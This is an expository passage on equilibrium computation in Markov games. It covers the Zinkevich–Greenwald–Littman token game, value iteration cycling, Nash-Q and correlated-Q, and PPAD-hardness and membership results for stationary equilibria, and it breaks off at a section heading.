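The example comes from *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005). Two players share a token. Player 1 holds it in state 1, and player 2 holds it in state 2. The holder either keeps the token, which leaves the state unchanged, or sends it to the other player. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are as follows.

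| Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 earns the most when player 2 keeps the token, and player 2 earns the most when player 1 sends it.

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best to send the token back, which is worth $36/7\approx 5.14$ to player 2 when holding the token, compared with 4 for keeping it. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing by sending and 4 by keeping. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep too, since a token sent to player 1 never returns. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 gets 9 by sending and 4 by keeping. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". They find it surprising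 that randomness is necessary, because only one player acts at a time and neither player has anything to hide.

To find the equilibrium, let player 1 send with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Both must be indifferent. A player who always keeps the token gets $1/(1-\tfrac34)=4$, so sending must also be worth 4. For player 1, this means

$$\tfrac34\,V_1(2)=4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_1(2)=\tfrac{16}{3}.$$

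$V_1(2)$ also depends on player 2's action. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets $3+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}=7$, and if player 2 sends, player 1 gets $\tfrac34\cdot 4=3$. Therefore $7(1-q)+3q=\tfrac{16}{3}$, which gives $q=5/12$. The same calculation for player 2 gives $V_2(1)=\tfrac{16}{3}$ and $4(1-p)+6p=\tfrac{16}{3}$, so $p=2/3$, and the only stationary equilibrium is $(p,q)=(2/3,\,5/12)$.

Value iteration starts with all estimates at zero. Only the player holding the token has a choice, so solving a stage game means choosing that player's better action. The table shows the value of the two actions to each player when that player holds the token.

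| Round | Player 1: keep / send | Choice | Player 2: keep / send | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.00 | keep | 1.00 / 0.00 | keep |
| 2 | 1.75 / 2.25 | send | 1.75 / 0.00 | keep |
| 3 | 2.69 / 3.94 | send | 2.31 / 2.81 | send |
| 4 | 3.95 / 1.27 | keep | 3.11 / 3.23 | send |
| 5 | 3.96 / 2.21 | keep | 3.43 / 2.43 | keep |
| 6 | 3.97 / 3.91 | keep | 3.57 / 1.82 | keep |
| 7 | 3.98 / 5.18 | send | 3.68 / 1.36 | keep |

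Round 7 has the same choices as round 2, and from then on the choices repeat every five rounds. The estimates also approach a cycle, in which player 1's value when holding the token goes through 6.10, 6.82, 6.12, 5.59 and 5.19, so it never converges to the equilibrium value of 4.

Starting near the equilibrium does not help. At the exact equilibrium values, keeping and sending both give player 1 a payoff of 4, so every probability of sending is an equilibrium of the stage game. Player 2's payoff is 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends, so only a sending probability of $p=2/3$ gives player 2 the correct value of $16/3$. Nothing in the stage game singles out that probability. If the estimate of $V_1(2)$ is slightly above $16/3$, player 1 strictly prefers to send and player 2's new value is 6, whereas an estimate slightly below $16/3$ makes the new value 4. No selection rule can remove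 this jump, because the stage game has only one equilibrium when player 1's two payoffs differ.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration, when started from estimates of zero, fails to reach the equilibrium values of this game, whatever rule is used to select an equilibrium of the stage game. If the rule maximises the players' total payoff, value iteration fails in all NoSDE games and from all starting estimates.

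### What action values leave out

Even correct equilibrium action values are not always enough to find a stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every NoSDE game there is another with different rewards and the same equilibrium action values, but a different equilibrium policy and different state values.

Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, give a family of such games. For example, we can add 1 to player 1's reward whenever player 1 sends the token or player 2 keeps it. Player 2's rewards stay the same, and player 1 still sends with probability 2/3.

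| At equilibrium | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's value if it keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1's value if it sends | $0+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}=4$ | $1+\tfrac34\cdot4=4$ |
| Player 1's value if player 2 keeps | $3+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}=7$ | $4+\tfrac34\cdot4=7$ |
| Player 1's value if player 2 sends | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1's value in state 2 | 16/3 | 4 |
| Probability that player 2 sends | 5/12 | 3/4 |

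An algorithm that computes a policy only from a table of action values must return the same policy for both games, so it will be wrong in at least one. For example, if player 2 uses 5/12 in the changed game, player 1 can raise its value in state 1 from 6.51 to 7.05 by always sending.

The theorem rules out any method that derives its final policy from the action values alone, including the versions of value iteration and Q-learning in use at the time. Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, cite it as showing that no algorithm based on state values or action values can find a stationary equilibrium. This is broader than what Zinkevich and colleagues proved, because the state values in the table do distinguish the two games and, together with the action values, determine $q$. Hansen and Nie note that in any two-player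 turn-based game, one can efficiently compute an equilibrium policy from the game and the equilibrium state values.

Zinkevich and colleagues suggested storing both kinds of value. Finding the right values is then difficult, and Jin and colleagues regard their hardness result for turn-based games as the answer to that suggestion. They also suspect that other methods that use action values in their updates, such as policy iteration and actor-critic algorithms, fail for similar reasons. The theorem does not establish this, because those methods can store a policy separately. Pérolat and colleagues also store policies separately, and adjust them together with the values until the values match both the policies' returns and the returns of best responses to them.

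### Cyclic equilibria

The cycling estimates still yield a nonstationary solution. If value iteration starts from zero and runs for $T$ rounds, its policies form an equilibrium of the game that ends after $T$ steps. The players use the policies in reverse order, because each round's policy is optimal when the policies from earlier rounds follow it. When the policies repeat, the players can go around the cycle forever, again in reverse order. Zinkevich and colleagues call this nonstationary Markov policy a cyclic equilibrium. The players need a common clock to follow it.

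In the token game, play settles into a five-step pattern from any starting point. Player 1 sends the token, and player 2 keeps it for three steps and then sends it back. Player 1 earns 9 per cycle and player 2 earns 6, or 1.8 and 1.2 per step. The stationary equilibrium gives them long-run averages of only about 1.21 and 1.13.

The clock makes the pattern stable. If player 1 keeps the token one extra step, it earns 1 immediately but loses the first of player 2's three keeps, worth $\tfrac34\cdot3=2.25$, because player 2 still returns the token on schedule. Player 2 has a weaker reason to return the token on time, since keeping it one extra step would lower player 2's value by only 1/8.

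To find such cycles in other games, Zinkevich and colleagues run value iteration for $T$ rounds and look for an earlier round whose estimates are close to the final ones. If the closest match is $k$ rounds back and differs by $\varepsilon$, the last $k$ policies form a cyclic equilibrium up to an error of $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. A match must eventually appear because the estimates are bounded, but this argument gives no useful limit on the number of rounds or the length of the cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues left both questions open.

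Some cycles are very long. In an example from a talk by Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), also called *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, the holder of the token either sends it, for no reward, or ends the game. If player 1 ends the game, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −2. If player 2 ends it, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets −1. The cycle has 4 policies when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 2/3, 8 when it is 0.9, and 693,149 when it is 0.999999, and both players send in all but three of those 693,149. Player 1 will wait for a reward of 2 rather than take 1 now, unless the wait is long enough for discounting to halve the 2, which takes about $\ln 2/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A stationary policy for the same game needs only one probability per player.

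Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997) had already studied a three-player game without discounting in which all equilibria are cyclic, in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. A discounted game always has a stationary equilibrium also, but value iteration finds a cycle instead.

### Nash-Q, friend-or-foe Q and correlated-Q

Q-learning is a version of value iteration for players who don't know the rewards and transition probabilities. After the players take the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and reach $s'$, it updates

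$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\big(r_i+\gamma V_i(s')\big),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one observation moves the estimate. With several players, the algorithms differ in how they obtain $V_i(s')$ from the stage game at $s'$.

Nash-Q (Hu and Wellman, 1998) uses player $i$'s payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so each learner must estimate the action values of all the players. The original convergence proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) identifies a flaw in the lemma's proof, gives a counterexample, and shows that the lemma holds under stronger assumptions.

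*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) proves convergence if, throughout learning, either every stage game has a global optimum or every stage game has a saddle point, and the learners use that equilibrium in their updates. A global optimum is an equilibrium that gives all players their highest possible payoffs at once. A saddle point is an equilibrium in which no player would be worse off if the others deviated. Either condition removes the jumps in equilibrium payoffs. At a global optimum, a player's payoff is the largest entry in its own table, so the single-player argument applies. At a saddle point, payoffs also cannot change by more than the largest change in any table entry.

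Ordinary conflicts of interest violate both conditions. At the crossing, each driver does best by going while the other waits, so the game has no global optimum. It also has no saddle point, because in each equilibrium one driver can hurt the other by deviating. The token game violates the conditions in round 3. Player 1's choice to send is a global optimum but not a saddle point, because player 2 prefers that choice. Player 2's choice to send is a saddle point but not a global optimum, because it is the worse outcome for player 1.

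Even if the true equilibrium values satisfy one of the conditions, the estimates made during learning may not. Bowling and Veloso object that nobody can predict whether the assumption will keep holding.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games for two players, and the stage games in both violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Players using Nash-Q were still more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than players using single-agent Q-learning.

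Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoided equilibrium selection by having each player treat the others as friends or foes. A player assumes that friends will choose what is best for it and foes what is worst. Its update depends only on its own action values, and learning always converges. But the assumption may be false. If both players in the token game treat each other as friends, both always send, and player 1 gets 0 when it could get 4 by keeping. If they treat each other as foes, both always keep, and player 1 gets 4 when it could get 9 by sending.

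Greenwald and Hall's correlated-Q (2003) uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, which is a CCE where no player gains by deviating even after seeing its own recommendation. They proposed selecting the equilibrium that maximises the players' total payoff, the lowest payoff, the highest payoff, or the payoff of one designated player. In *Correlated Q-Learning* (2005), Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich report that the algorithm learned equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games. They proved convergence for some variants, but only in zero-sum games and games where the players have identical rewards. In a turn-based game, only one player acts at a time, so a correlated signal has nothing to coordinate. Correlated-Q therefore chooses the token holder's better action, as Nash-Q does, and both fail in the token game.

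Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games with deterministic transitions, integer rewards from 0 to 99 and a discount factor of 3/4. In turn-based games with 2 to 5 states, it usually converged to a stationary equilibrium. Of the games where it failed, 48 per cent had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration did not converge to. Failure was more common with simultaneous moves, especially in games with many states, because a cycle in any part of the game is enough to prevent convergence. They also tested eight update rules, including the friend, foe, Nash and correlated versions, on games with 10 states and 3 actions per player. In 26 per cent of these games, none of the eight rules converged to a stationary equilibrium. The rule that maximises total payoff converged to a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99 per cent of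 the time.

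## Why computing a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard

Value iteration fails on the token game, and PPAD-hardness is evidence that no other algorithm can find stationary equilibria efficiently in general. An algorithm that did so would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The problem is PPAD-hard even when two players take turns, each state offers at most two actions, and the discount factor is 1/2.

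### End-of-the-Line

Computer scientists usually argue that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but computing a stationary equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would let us efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A stationary equilibrium always exists, and a proposed one is easy to check. Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed in 1991 that if a search problem with these two properties were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

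Papadimitriou therefore proposed in 1994 to classify such problems by the argument that proves a solution exists. For PPAD, the argument is about finite directed graphs in which every node has at most one incoming and at most one outgoing edge. Such a graph consists of separate paths and cycles. If a node has an outgoing edge but no incoming one, it starts a path, and that path must end at another node.

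The End-of-the-Line problem asks for an end of a path in a graph too large to write down. Its nodes are the strings of $n$ bits, and the input consists of two circuits, one that computes a node's successor and another that computes its predecessor. An edge runs from $x$ to $y$ if the successor of $x$ is $y$ and the predecessor of $y$ is $x$. The all-zero string starts a path, and the task is to find any other node at which a path starts or ends. Following the path from the all-zero string always works, but with 100 bits the path may have $2^{100}$ nodes, or about $10^{30}$. The circuits might permit a shortcut, but nobody knows a general way to find one.

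PPAD contains the search problems that one can efficiently translate into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if one can efficiently translate End-of-the-Line into it, so an efficient algorithm for the problem could also be used to solve End-of-the-Line efficiently. A problem that is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard is PPAD-complete.

PPAD-hardness does not rule out an efficient algorithm. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, so an unconditional proof that none exists would also settle the P versus NP question. PPAD-hardness also concerns the worst case. The proofs below construct particular games, and an algorithm that fails on those may do well on others, as value iteration did on many random games. The proofs also do not show hardness for restricted classes of games that exclude the constructed ones.

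### Games with one state

In a Markov game with a single state, a stationary equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, so computing equilibria is at least as hard in Markov games as in one-shot games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, together with Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete, even for two players, when ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

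Markov games might still be tractable when the players take turns, because the hardness comes entirely from simultaneous choices within a state. They might also be tractable when larger errors are allowed, because the hardness requires the error ε to be very small. For a fixed ε, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game with $n$ actions per player in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

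### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, no single state is difficult, because only one player acts there and it just picks its best action. Any difficulty must come from how the states are connected. In 2022, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that for some constant ε it is PPAD-hard to find a perfect ε-Nash equilibrium in two-player turn-based games with a discount factor of 1/2. Jin and colleagues proved the same for turn-based games in which the number of players grows with the size of the game. With this discount factor the average game lasts two steps, so the hardness does not depend on long horizons. The hardness also extends to stationary coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs), which are equivalent to Nash equilibria in turn-based games.

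Both proofs start from generalized circuits, in which each node holds a number between 0 and 1 and gates require one node to be, for example, the sum of two others. The gates may form loops, so one cannot just calculate the numbers in order. Finding numbers that satisfy every gate up to a small constant error is PPAD-hard. The proofs replace each gate with a gadget, a small group of states in which any approximate equilibrium must reproduce the gate's constraint.

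If a different player controls each state, the gadgets fit together easily. With only two players, gadgets can conflict by requiring different rewards for the same player. Daskalakis and colleagues prevent this by rewriting the circuit so that its nodes have a suitable colouring. An ε-equilibrium also permits a player to take bad actions rarely. They delete these actions, but this raises the error to as much as $6\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)}$. For ε = 0.0005 and γ = 1/2, that is about 0.19. Their final theorem does not specify the constant ε.

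### Pure-Circuit

Hansen and Nie found a much simpler proof in October 2025. They start from Pure-Circuit, a problem that Argyrios Deligkas and three colleagues introduced in 2022 and proved PPAD-complete. Each node of a Pure-Circuit instance takes the value 0, 1 or ⊥, which stands for "undecided". There are three kinds of gate:

- **NOT** has one input and one output. If the input is 0 the output must be 1, and if the input is 1 the output must be 0.
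- **OR** has two inputs and one output. If either input is 1 the output must be 1, and if both are 0 the output must be 0.
- **PURIFY** has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

When the inputs of a NOT or OR gate don't determine its output, the output can take any value. The value ⊥ guarantees that a solution exists even when the gates form loops. Three NOT gates in a ring have no solution in zeros and ones, but setting all three nodes to ⊥ satisfies every gate. If a circuit had only NOT and OR gates, setting every node to ⊥ would always work and the problem would be trivial. PURIFY gates make the problem hard because they rule out that assignment.

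### From circuit to game

Hansen and Nie turn each node of the circuit into a state. The player who controls state $u$ chooses between actions 0 and 1, and $p_u$ is the probability of choosing 1. To illustrate, let ε be 0.0005. We read the node's value as 0 if $p_u$ is at most 0.05, as 1 if $p_u$ is at least 0.93, and as ⊥ otherwise. These cut-offs are slightly rounder than Hansen and Nie's.

The players strictly alternate, and a player never receives a reward in the states it controls. The other player receives a reward of 1 when the controller of $u$ chooses 1, and neither player receives a reward when the controller chooses 0.

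Suppose player 1 is choosing an action in its state $v$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the reward at the next step has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma = 1/4$. After that, player 1 can receive rewards only at every second step, with weights 1/16, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 1/12. An action that leads to state $u$ is therefore worth between $p_u/4$ and $p_u/4 + 1/12$ to player 1.

The other action leads to an auxiliary state, where player 1 receives a fixed reward $R$. After that, no player receives any reward. This action is worth exactly $R/4$. A gadget thus makes player 1 compare $p_u$ with a fixed number, with some uncertainty because of the 1/12.

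For a NOT gate with input $u$ and output $v$, action 0 leads to $u$ and action 1 leads to the auxiliary state. If we set $R=0.65$, action 1 is worth 0.1625.

- If $u$ reads 0, then $p_u\le 0.05$ and action 0 is worth at most $0.0125+0.0833=0.0958$. Action 1 is better by at least 0.0667. If player 1 chooses action 0 with probability $q$, it could gain at least $0.0667q$ by always choosing action 1. In a perfect ε-equilibrium this gain is at most 0.0005, so $q$ is at most 0.0075. Hence $p_v\ge 0.9925$, and $v$ reads 1.
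- If $u$ reads 1, then $p_u\ge 0.93$ and action 0 is worth at least 0.2325, which is at least 0.07 more than action 1. Player 1 therefore chooses action 1 with a probability of at most $0.0005/0.07\approx0.007$, and $v$ reads 0.

In general, if one action is worth $D$ more than the other, the player chooses the worse one with probability at most $\varepsilon/D$. The same calculation shows that the other gadgets work with the following rewards.

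| Output state | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | The input | Auxiliary state, $R=0.65$ |
| OR | Auxiliary state, $R=0.43$ | Either input, with probability 1/2 each |
| PURIFY, output $v_0$ | Auxiliary state, $R=0.88$ | The input |
| PURIFY, output $v_1$ | Auxiliary state, $R=0.44$ | The input |

The two outputs of a PURIFY gate differ only in the reward. The high reward makes $v_0$ read 0 whenever $p_u$ is at most 0.49, and the low reward makes $v_1$ read 1 whenever $p_u$ is at least 0.49. So at least one output always reads 0 or 1. Both outputs read 0 if $p_u$ is at most 0.05, and both read 1 if it is at least 0.93.

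Hansen and Nie need only two players because Pure-Circuit stays PPAD-complete when the nodes form two groups and every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other. Player 1 controls one group and player 2 the other. Each node is the output of only one gate, so that gate alone determines where the actions in the node's state lead. A node may be an input to several gates, but they all require its state to give the opponent a reward of 1 when the controller chooses 1. The conflicts that Daskalakis and colleagues had to prevent therefore do not arise.

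The game has one state per node plus a fixed number of auxiliary states, so we can write it down quickly. An algorithm that finds a perfect 0.0005-equilibrium of the game gives us the probabilities $p_u$. These give a solution to the circuit, which we can translate back into a solution to End-of-the-Line.

### How large an error the proof allows

The OR gadget limits the size of ε. Let $\ell$ be the cut-off for reading 0 and $h$ the cut-off for reading 1. The gadget needs a reward $R$ that satisfies

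$$\ell+\tfrac13+\frac{4\varepsilon}{\ell}\;\le\;R\;\le\;\frac h2-\frac{4\varepsilon}{1-h}.$$

The lower bound ensures that the output reads 0 when both inputs do, and the upper bound ensures that it reads 1 when only one input does. The upper bound contains $h/2$ because action 1 reaches that input only half the time. Such an $R$ exists if

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{h/2-\ell-1/3}{4\left(\frac1\ell+\frac1{1-h}\right)}.$$

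The right-hand side is largest at $\ell=(2-\sqrt2)/12\approx0.049$ and $h=(7-\sqrt2)/6\approx0.931$, where it equals $(3-2\sqrt2)/288$, or about 0.0006. Finding a perfect ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below this number.

Values in these games lie between 0 and 1, so 0.0006 is a very small error. The proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always gets within 0.01, and Hansen and Nie regard raising their bound as an interesting open problem.

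*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) proves that finding an approximate solution to a generalized circuit is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for every constant error of 1/6 or more. A hardness proof that reduces from generalized circuits must therefore keep the gate error below 1/6. Pure-Circuit has no such limit because its values are not approximate.

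### Averaging over starting states

The open problem described earlier requires only an ε-equilibrium averaged over μ, not a perfect equilibrium. Players may therefore still gain a lot by deviating in a few states, and each such state can make a gate in the reduction fail.

Suppose μ is uniform over the $S$ states of Hansen and Nie's game. A state can violate its gate only if its controller could gain more than 0.0005 by deviating from that state. By the earlier bound of $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$, a player whose average gain is at most ε can gain at most $\varepsilon S$ from any one state, so every gate works if ε is below $0.0005/S$.

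Daskalakis and colleagues prove in this way that finding a stationary equilibrium with an average error of $c/S$ is PPAD-hard for some constant $c$. An algorithm that solves the open problem may take time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so it would have to find an equilibrium with this error in polynomial time. No such algorithm exists for unrestricted games unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

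This does not exclude algorithms that are efficient for each fixed ε but slow down sharply as ε shrinks. Suppose ε is 0.000005, which is 1 per cent of 0.0005. Each player may then gain more than 0.0005 in up to 1 per cent of the states, so up to 2 per cent of the states may violate their gates. To exclude such algorithms, the circuit problem would have to stay hard even when a small constant fraction of the gates may fail.

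Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that it does. They called this the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, after the PCP theorem, which implies that for many NP-hard problems even satisfying almost all of the constraints is hard. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives a precise version of the conjecture, in which, for some constants $\tau$ between 0 and 1/4 and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it is PPAD-hard to assign numbers to a generalized circuit's nodes so that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of its gates are satisfied up to an error of $\tau$, even if each node is used as an input at most twice. The original conjecture also requires a quasilinear translation from End-of-the-Line, so the circuit can be larger than the End-of-the-Line instance by at most logarithmic factors.

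An internal OpenAI model has proved the conjecture in this stronger, quasilinear form. OpenAI released the preprint, dated September 25, 2026, on October 6 along with many other mathematical results. It announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that it would add more. It did not say there whether the proof of PCP-for-PPAD was among them.

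For Markov games, the proof makes the other half of Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem unconditional. For some constant ε, it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium in two-player turn-based games with a discount factor of 1/2, even when the error is averaged over μ. The same is true of stationary CCEs. So unless PPAD equals P, no algorithm for unrestricted games can be efficient for every fixed ε, under either the perfect or the averaged notion.

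Because of OpenAI's proof, some results outside Markov games also no longer depend on the conjecture. One is a theorem by Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) on Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods. Another is from *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, in which Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) study a market mechanism for assigning goods such as dormitory rooms. They mention OpenAI's proof but still state their theorem as conditional on the conjecture.

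Unlike Hansen and Nie's result, the new hardness result for the averaged notion does not give an explicit ε. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos call it a major open problem to find an explicit fraction $\delta$ of gates that may fail for which the circuit problem is still hard. They show that if more than 1/5 of the gates may fail, one can solve generalized circuits in polynomial time for any constant gate error, so $\delta$ cannot exceed 1/5 unless PPAD equals P.

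### The Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD

A problem can be PPAD-hard and still have an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial. To predict running times, researchers make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, under which End-of-the-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is now the combined length of the two circuits' descriptions. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor of a power of $\log n$.

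Aviad Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, under this hypothesis, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game with $n$ actions per player takes time $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$ for some constant ε. The algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is therefore close to the best possible. Turn-based Markov games take much longer under the same hypothesis. Finding a perfect 0.0005-equilibrium in a two-player turn-based game with $S$ states takes time at least $2^{S^{c}}$ in the worst case, for some constant $c>0$, because the translation from End-of-the-Line enlarges the instance only polynomially.

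The hypothesis also implies hardness for much larger errors when there are more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under it, for every ε below 1 there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in one-shot games. One-shot games are one-state Markov games, so this applies to Markov games too. The result is nearly the strongest possible, since any set of policies is a 1-equilibrium when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

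The original Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a different problem, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 by finding faster algorithms.

These algorithms also speed up End-of-the-Line, because one can write the search for the end of a path as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to that of the two circuits. But the speed-up is too small to refute the hypothesis for PPAD. Deng, Li and colleagues point out that the new algorithms only divide the exponent by a power of $\log n$, which the hypothesis already allows for. If $n$ is a million, dividing the exponent by $\log_2 n$ reduces $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps to about $2^{50{,}000}$.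 An algorithm that solved End-of-the-Line in time $2^{\sqrt n}$ would refute the hypothesis.

None of this affects the PPAD-hardness results, including those that depended on PCP-for-PPAD, because they rely on the weaker assumption that End-of-the-Line has no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Membership in PPAD

Deng, Mguni and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, proved that finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is in PPAD, even when players move simultaneously. The proof that an equilibrium exists suggests why, because the equilibria are the fixed points of a continuous function on the set of policies. One can cut this set into small cells and link neighbouring cells by a rule that gives each cell at most one predecessor and one successor. Apart from a known starting cell, the resulting paths start and end only at cells that contain approximate fixed points, so finding such a cell is an End-of-the-Line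 problem.

Finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete. In principle, one can translate any Markov game into a two-player one-shot game that is only polynomially larger, find an equilibrium of that game, and translate it back into an approximate stationary equilibrium of the Markov game. So a polynomial-time algorithm for finding exact equilibria of two-player one-shot games would also give one for finding approximate stationary equilibria of Markov games.

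### Exact equilibria with two players

The argument with small cells gives only approximate fixed points. Hansen and Nie prove that finding an exact stationary equilibrium in two-player turn-based games is also in PPAD.

The argument uses a theorem by Etessami and Yannakakis that PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a piecewise linear function. Such a function uses only addition, subtraction, maximum, minimum and multiplication by constants. The usual equations for a stationary equilibrium are not piecewise linear, because at a state that player 2 controls, player 1's value depends on products of player 2's action probabilities and player 1's values at later states, all of which are unknown.

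Hansen and Nie avoid the products by searching only for the values, not the policies. They turn any guess at the values into a new guess as follows.

1. For each state and action, compute what the action is worth to each player if the current guess is correct.
2. Give the player who controls the state the value of its best action.
3. Give the other player any value between the lowest and the highest that the controller's best actions would provide.

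Step 3 leaves no choice when the controller has a single best action, but a controller that is indifferent between several could mix them to produce any value in the range. In the token game, for example, step 3 allows player 2 any value from 4 to 6 in state 1, but a guess that reproduces itself must use the equilibrium value of 16/3. Given such a guess, linear programming finds action probabilities that produce it.

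The method depends on having only two players. With three, the controller's probabilities would have to produce the right values for both other players at once. If each value is chosen separately from its own range, there may be no single set of probabilities that produces both.

If the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of a two-player turn-based game are rational, the game has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities, which an algorithm can write down exactly. Hansen and Nie show that Lemke's algorithm, a pivoting method similar to the simplex method for linear programming, could in principle compute one, and they ask whether a version of it would work well in practice. The algorithm is unlikely to be fast on every game because the problem is still PPAD-complete.

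### Exact equilibria with three or more players

In Hansen and Nie's three-player example of an irrational equilibrium, the players act in turn around a ring. Each player either passes to the next or stops the game. The discount factor is 1/2, and the rewards depend on an integer $a$.

With $a=2$, a player who stops gets 1, the player who acted just before gets 466/7, and the remaining player loses 680/7. Each player therefore does best when the next player stops and worst when the player after that stops. These rewards lie outside the usual range from 0 to 1, but rescaling them all in the same way would not change the exact equilibria.

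Hansen and Nie show that in equilibrium all three players must pass with the same probability $x$, strictly between 0 and 1. Each player must therefore be indifferent between stopping, which is worth 1, and passing:

$$1=\tfrac{233}{7}(1-x)-\tfrac{170}{7}\,x(1-x)+\tfrac18x^2.$$

The terms on the right correspond to the next player stopping, the player after that stopping, and play returning to the first player, with discounting included. The equation simplifies to $1367x^2-3224x+1808=0$, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is

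$$x=\frac{1612-252\sqrt2}{1367}\approx0.9185.$$

Other values of $a$ produce equilibria that contain $\sqrt a$. No algorithm can write such numbers as fractions, so finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player turn-based game is not in PPAD.

A fourth player makes it possible to turn these irrational numbers into a computational problem called SQRTSUM, which asks whether $\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_n}$ is at most $t$ for given positive integers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $t$. The sum may be extremely close to $t$, and nobody has proved that calculating the square roots to a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell which is larger. SQRTSUM has no known polynomial-time algorithm and is not known to be in NP.

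In Hansen and Nie's construction, player 4 acts in only one state, where it can accept a fixed reward or enter one of $n$ ring games, chosen at random. Player 4 takes no actions in the ring games, but its reward depends on who stops. Its expected payoff in the game built from $a_i$ is $p_i+q_i\sqrt{a_i}$ for some rational $p_i$ and $q_i$. Hansen and Nie choose the probability of entering each game so that all the square roots have equal weight in player 4's overall expected payoff, and they set the fixed reward so that entering is better exactly when the sum of the square roots exceeds $t$. Player 4's action in an exact equilibrium therefore shows whether the sum exceeds $t$. If the sum equals $t$, player 4 is indifferent, but a polynomial-time test can detect that case beforehand.

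The construction works only for exact equilibria. If the sum is extremely close to $t$, player 4 loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong action, so an ε-equilibrium may not determine the answer. Finding an ε-equilibrium remains in PPAD for any number of players.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that computing an exact equilibrium of a discounted Markov game is in the larger class FIXP. In FIXP, the function whose fixed point we seek can also multiply and divide variables. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that when players move simultaneously, finding an exact equilibrium is already FIXP-complete with three players and one state. Hansen and Nie leave open whether the problem is FIXP-hard for turn-based games with three or more players.

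## Algorithms for unrestricted games and what they guarantee

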